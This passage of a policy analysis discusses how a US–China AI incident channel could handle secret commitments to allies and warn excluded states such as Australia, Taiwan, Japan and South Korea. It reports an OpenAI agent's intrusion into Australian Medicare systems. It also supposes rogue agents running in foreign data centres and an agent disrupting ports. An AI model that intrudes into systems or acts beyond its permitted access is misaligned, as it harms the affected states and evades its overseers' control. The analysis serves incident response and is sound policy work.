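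An ally's intelligence service might tell Washington where the data centre is, on condition that Washington protect the source. American officers could not then ask Beijing about the data centre. The German government had the same problem in 1914, when it could not question Grey about the naval talks without exposing its spy. Beijing would not know that Washington had the location, so it would keep leaving the location out of its messages, and each new message would look to American readers like another attempt to deceive them.

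If an American company owned the data centre, Washington could ask the company where the agent was running and have the agent disconnected before Beijing had approved its first message. The omission would still harm trust, but it would no longer delay the response.

### The governments left out

Australia has the most direct experience of learning late about an AI incident. It did not hear about the Medicare intrusion for about twelve weeks, and then heard from OpenAI, not from the US government. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the Australian government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing 12 days after OpenAI's email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and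 investigating the facts".

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, travelled to California in early September to discuss AI with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other executives, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. OpenAI had found the intrusion the month before, so access to its leaders did not get Australia an early warning. On 21 September, Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call for control of the most advanced AI models.

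It is not publicly known whether anyone in the US government heard about the Medicare intrusion before Australia did. Either way, a US–China channel would not have helped Australia. If OpenAI's agents had entered Chinese and Australian systems in the same week, an agreement with Beijing could have required the US to warn China but left Australia, a US ally, waiting for an email.

A published US promise to Taiwan limits what Washington may discuss with Beijing. In the Six Assurances of 1982, the Reagan administration told Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult China in advance about arms sales to the island. Takahashi Kosuke, a Tokyo-based journalist, argued in May that any sign of Trump discussing those sales with Xi beforehand would shake the basis of American policy, according to the South Korean outlet Money Today. The Straits Times' *Taiwan cries foul after Xi presses Trump to change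 stance on island* reported that after the Beijing summit Trump called a delayed arms package a "negotiating chip". Neither Beijing nor Taipei can be sure how far the 1982 promise binds him.

Taiwan's government has publicly played down the danger. Its representative in Washington, Alexander Yui, said in October that communication between the United States and China could reduce misunderstanding and the risk of conflict, and that American relations with Taiwan should develop on a "separate track". He also acknowledged that keeping Taiwan's interests from being sidelined is a challenge, according to VOA's *Taiwan envoy sees no shift in US policy after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). A deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said that Taiwan had confirmed, partly through unofficial contacts, that American policy was unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's Japanese edition. Beijing cannot know exactly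 what American officials say in such contacts.

Taiwan and the United States also talk about AI. In January they signed statements on economic security and on Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and chips, according to AsiaOne's *US calls Taiwan 'vital partner' after high-level tech and AI talks*. In September Taiwan's digital minister discussed cooperation on AI and cybersecurity with officials and technology companies in Washington, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026). Neither announcement mentions warnings about AI incidents.

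Japan has tried to protect its interests by speaking to Trump both before and after he meets Xi. Takaichi saw him in New York two days before the September summit. Kenichi Doi of the Institute of Geoeconomics said Tokyo's priority was to prevent a US–China deal "at the expense of Japan's economic security or regional deterrence" (*Shadow of Xi summit hangs over Trump's high-stakes talks with Japan's Takaichi*, The Korea Times, 2026). She met Trump again in Manila two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Afterwards, a Japanese official said the government was "relieved that nothing major was decided" (*Japan Wary of U.S., Russia, China Holding Regular Summits*, Jiji Press, 2026). Tokyo still worries that meetings between the US, Russia and China could become regular.

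A senior South Korean official said he had told his Chinese counterpart that the Shenzhen summit "should not become another Yalta Conference". At Yalta in 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders discussed the future of Korea and other countries without them. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee, Takaichi stress security ties as concerns mount over a 'Second Yalta'*, a South Korean presidential official said Seoul's interests must be "fully reflected" in matters such as the Korean Peninsula. The Korea Times' editorial *Specter of another Yalta overstated* (2026) countered that the three powers wanted different things and were unlikely to agree on anything substantial about North Korea. The declaration does not mention North Korea, which supports the editorial's view. But Trump and Xi had also discussed North Korea in September and, as The Korea Times noted, the White House did not disclose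 what they said.

These officials were talking about summits, Taiwan, trade and nuclear weapons, but their concern could extend to the AI incident channel. Suppose a Chinese company's agent disrupted a Japanese port and an American one. Washington and Beijing might agree privately to call it an accident and say no more, to save a trade deal. Japan would then have to accept a judgement it had no part in making about damage on its own territory, or dispute it by publishing its evidence, which could undo the settlement.

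### What the two governments could disclose

Any remedy has to be modest. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. A demand that each side list its confidential commitments would fail, and allies would object to it as strongly as the two governments would.

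Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, the existing general rule against secret treaties, requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat as soon as possible, and the Secretariat to publish it. A state cannot invoke an unregistered agreement before a UN body, but the agreement remains valid. Under the League of Nations' stricter rule, a member's treaty was not binding until it was registered.

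Article 102 would do little about the promise in the data-centre example. A government that wants to keep a promise secret will not want to cite it at the United Nations, so the penalty does not deter it. The article also covers only agreements that bind states under international law, not political promises between ministers, non-binding memoranda or contracts with companies, and most of the relations described above probably take one of those forms. American law goes a little further. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report important non-binding arrangements to Congress as well as treaties, although it need not publish classified ones.

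A simpler measure would be for each side to state in general terms, before any incident, that it has commitments to others that may limit what it can say. In the example, if this convinced Beijing that 60% of innocent governments would leave out the location, rather than 20%, its suspicion after discovering the omission would be 47% instead of 73%. However, attackers could use the same statement to excuse an omission. If 90% of them left out the location instead of 80%, Beijing's suspicion would be 50%.

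The alert form could make this excuse harder to abuse. An officer would mark each empty field "not known" or "withheld" and say by when the sender would fill in the withheld ones. In the example, Beijing would have learned at hour 8 that Washington knew the location and expected to provide it by hour 16. Beijing might still have been angry, but it would not have found out later that Washington had concealed what it knew. An attacker could also mark fields "withheld" to gain a few hours, as it could with any short alert.

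The two governments could also promise that no commitment to anyone else would delay a notification. Article 103 of the UN Charter is a similar rule, putting members' obligations under the Charter above those under any other agreement. Neither side could verify the promise, and allies might share less intelligence with Washington if they thought its duty to notify Beijing came before its commitments to them. A narrower promise that covered only the timing of the alert would be easier to keep. The first alert would go out at hour 5 with or without the location, and the two governments could still protect their sources.

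The cause of the problem would be removed if the host agreed in writing, in advance, that either government could name the country, though not the building or its owner, in a confidential alert. Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate this with every important host, and some would ask for something in return, such as more chips or a promise that neither power would attack a data centre on their territory. Others might refuse because they did not want to admit that a dangerous agent could be running there, and companies that wanted to avoid attention could then move to those countries. Still, five or six agreements would cover many of the likely cases, and governments that had already consented would not have to decide during an emergency.

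Parallel notice would help the states that have been left out. Whoever warned Beijing or Washington would at the same time warn the host state and every other state whose networks the agent had entered. Australia would have benefited from this rule if OpenAI had first told Washington. Parallel notice would also make leaks more likely. If each recipient has a 5% chance of leaking a warning, the chance that at least one of five leaks it is 23%, so the parallel notices should contain even less detail than the alert.

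Taiwan would be the hardest case. China routinely objects to any contact between American and Taiwanese officials, as AsiaOne notes, so a message that listed Taiwan among the states informed could itself start a dispute. Washington could instead send Taipei a separate notice through the unofficial offices that the two use in place of embassies. It could tell Beijing in advance, without naming anyone, that it warns everyone whose networks an agent has entered.
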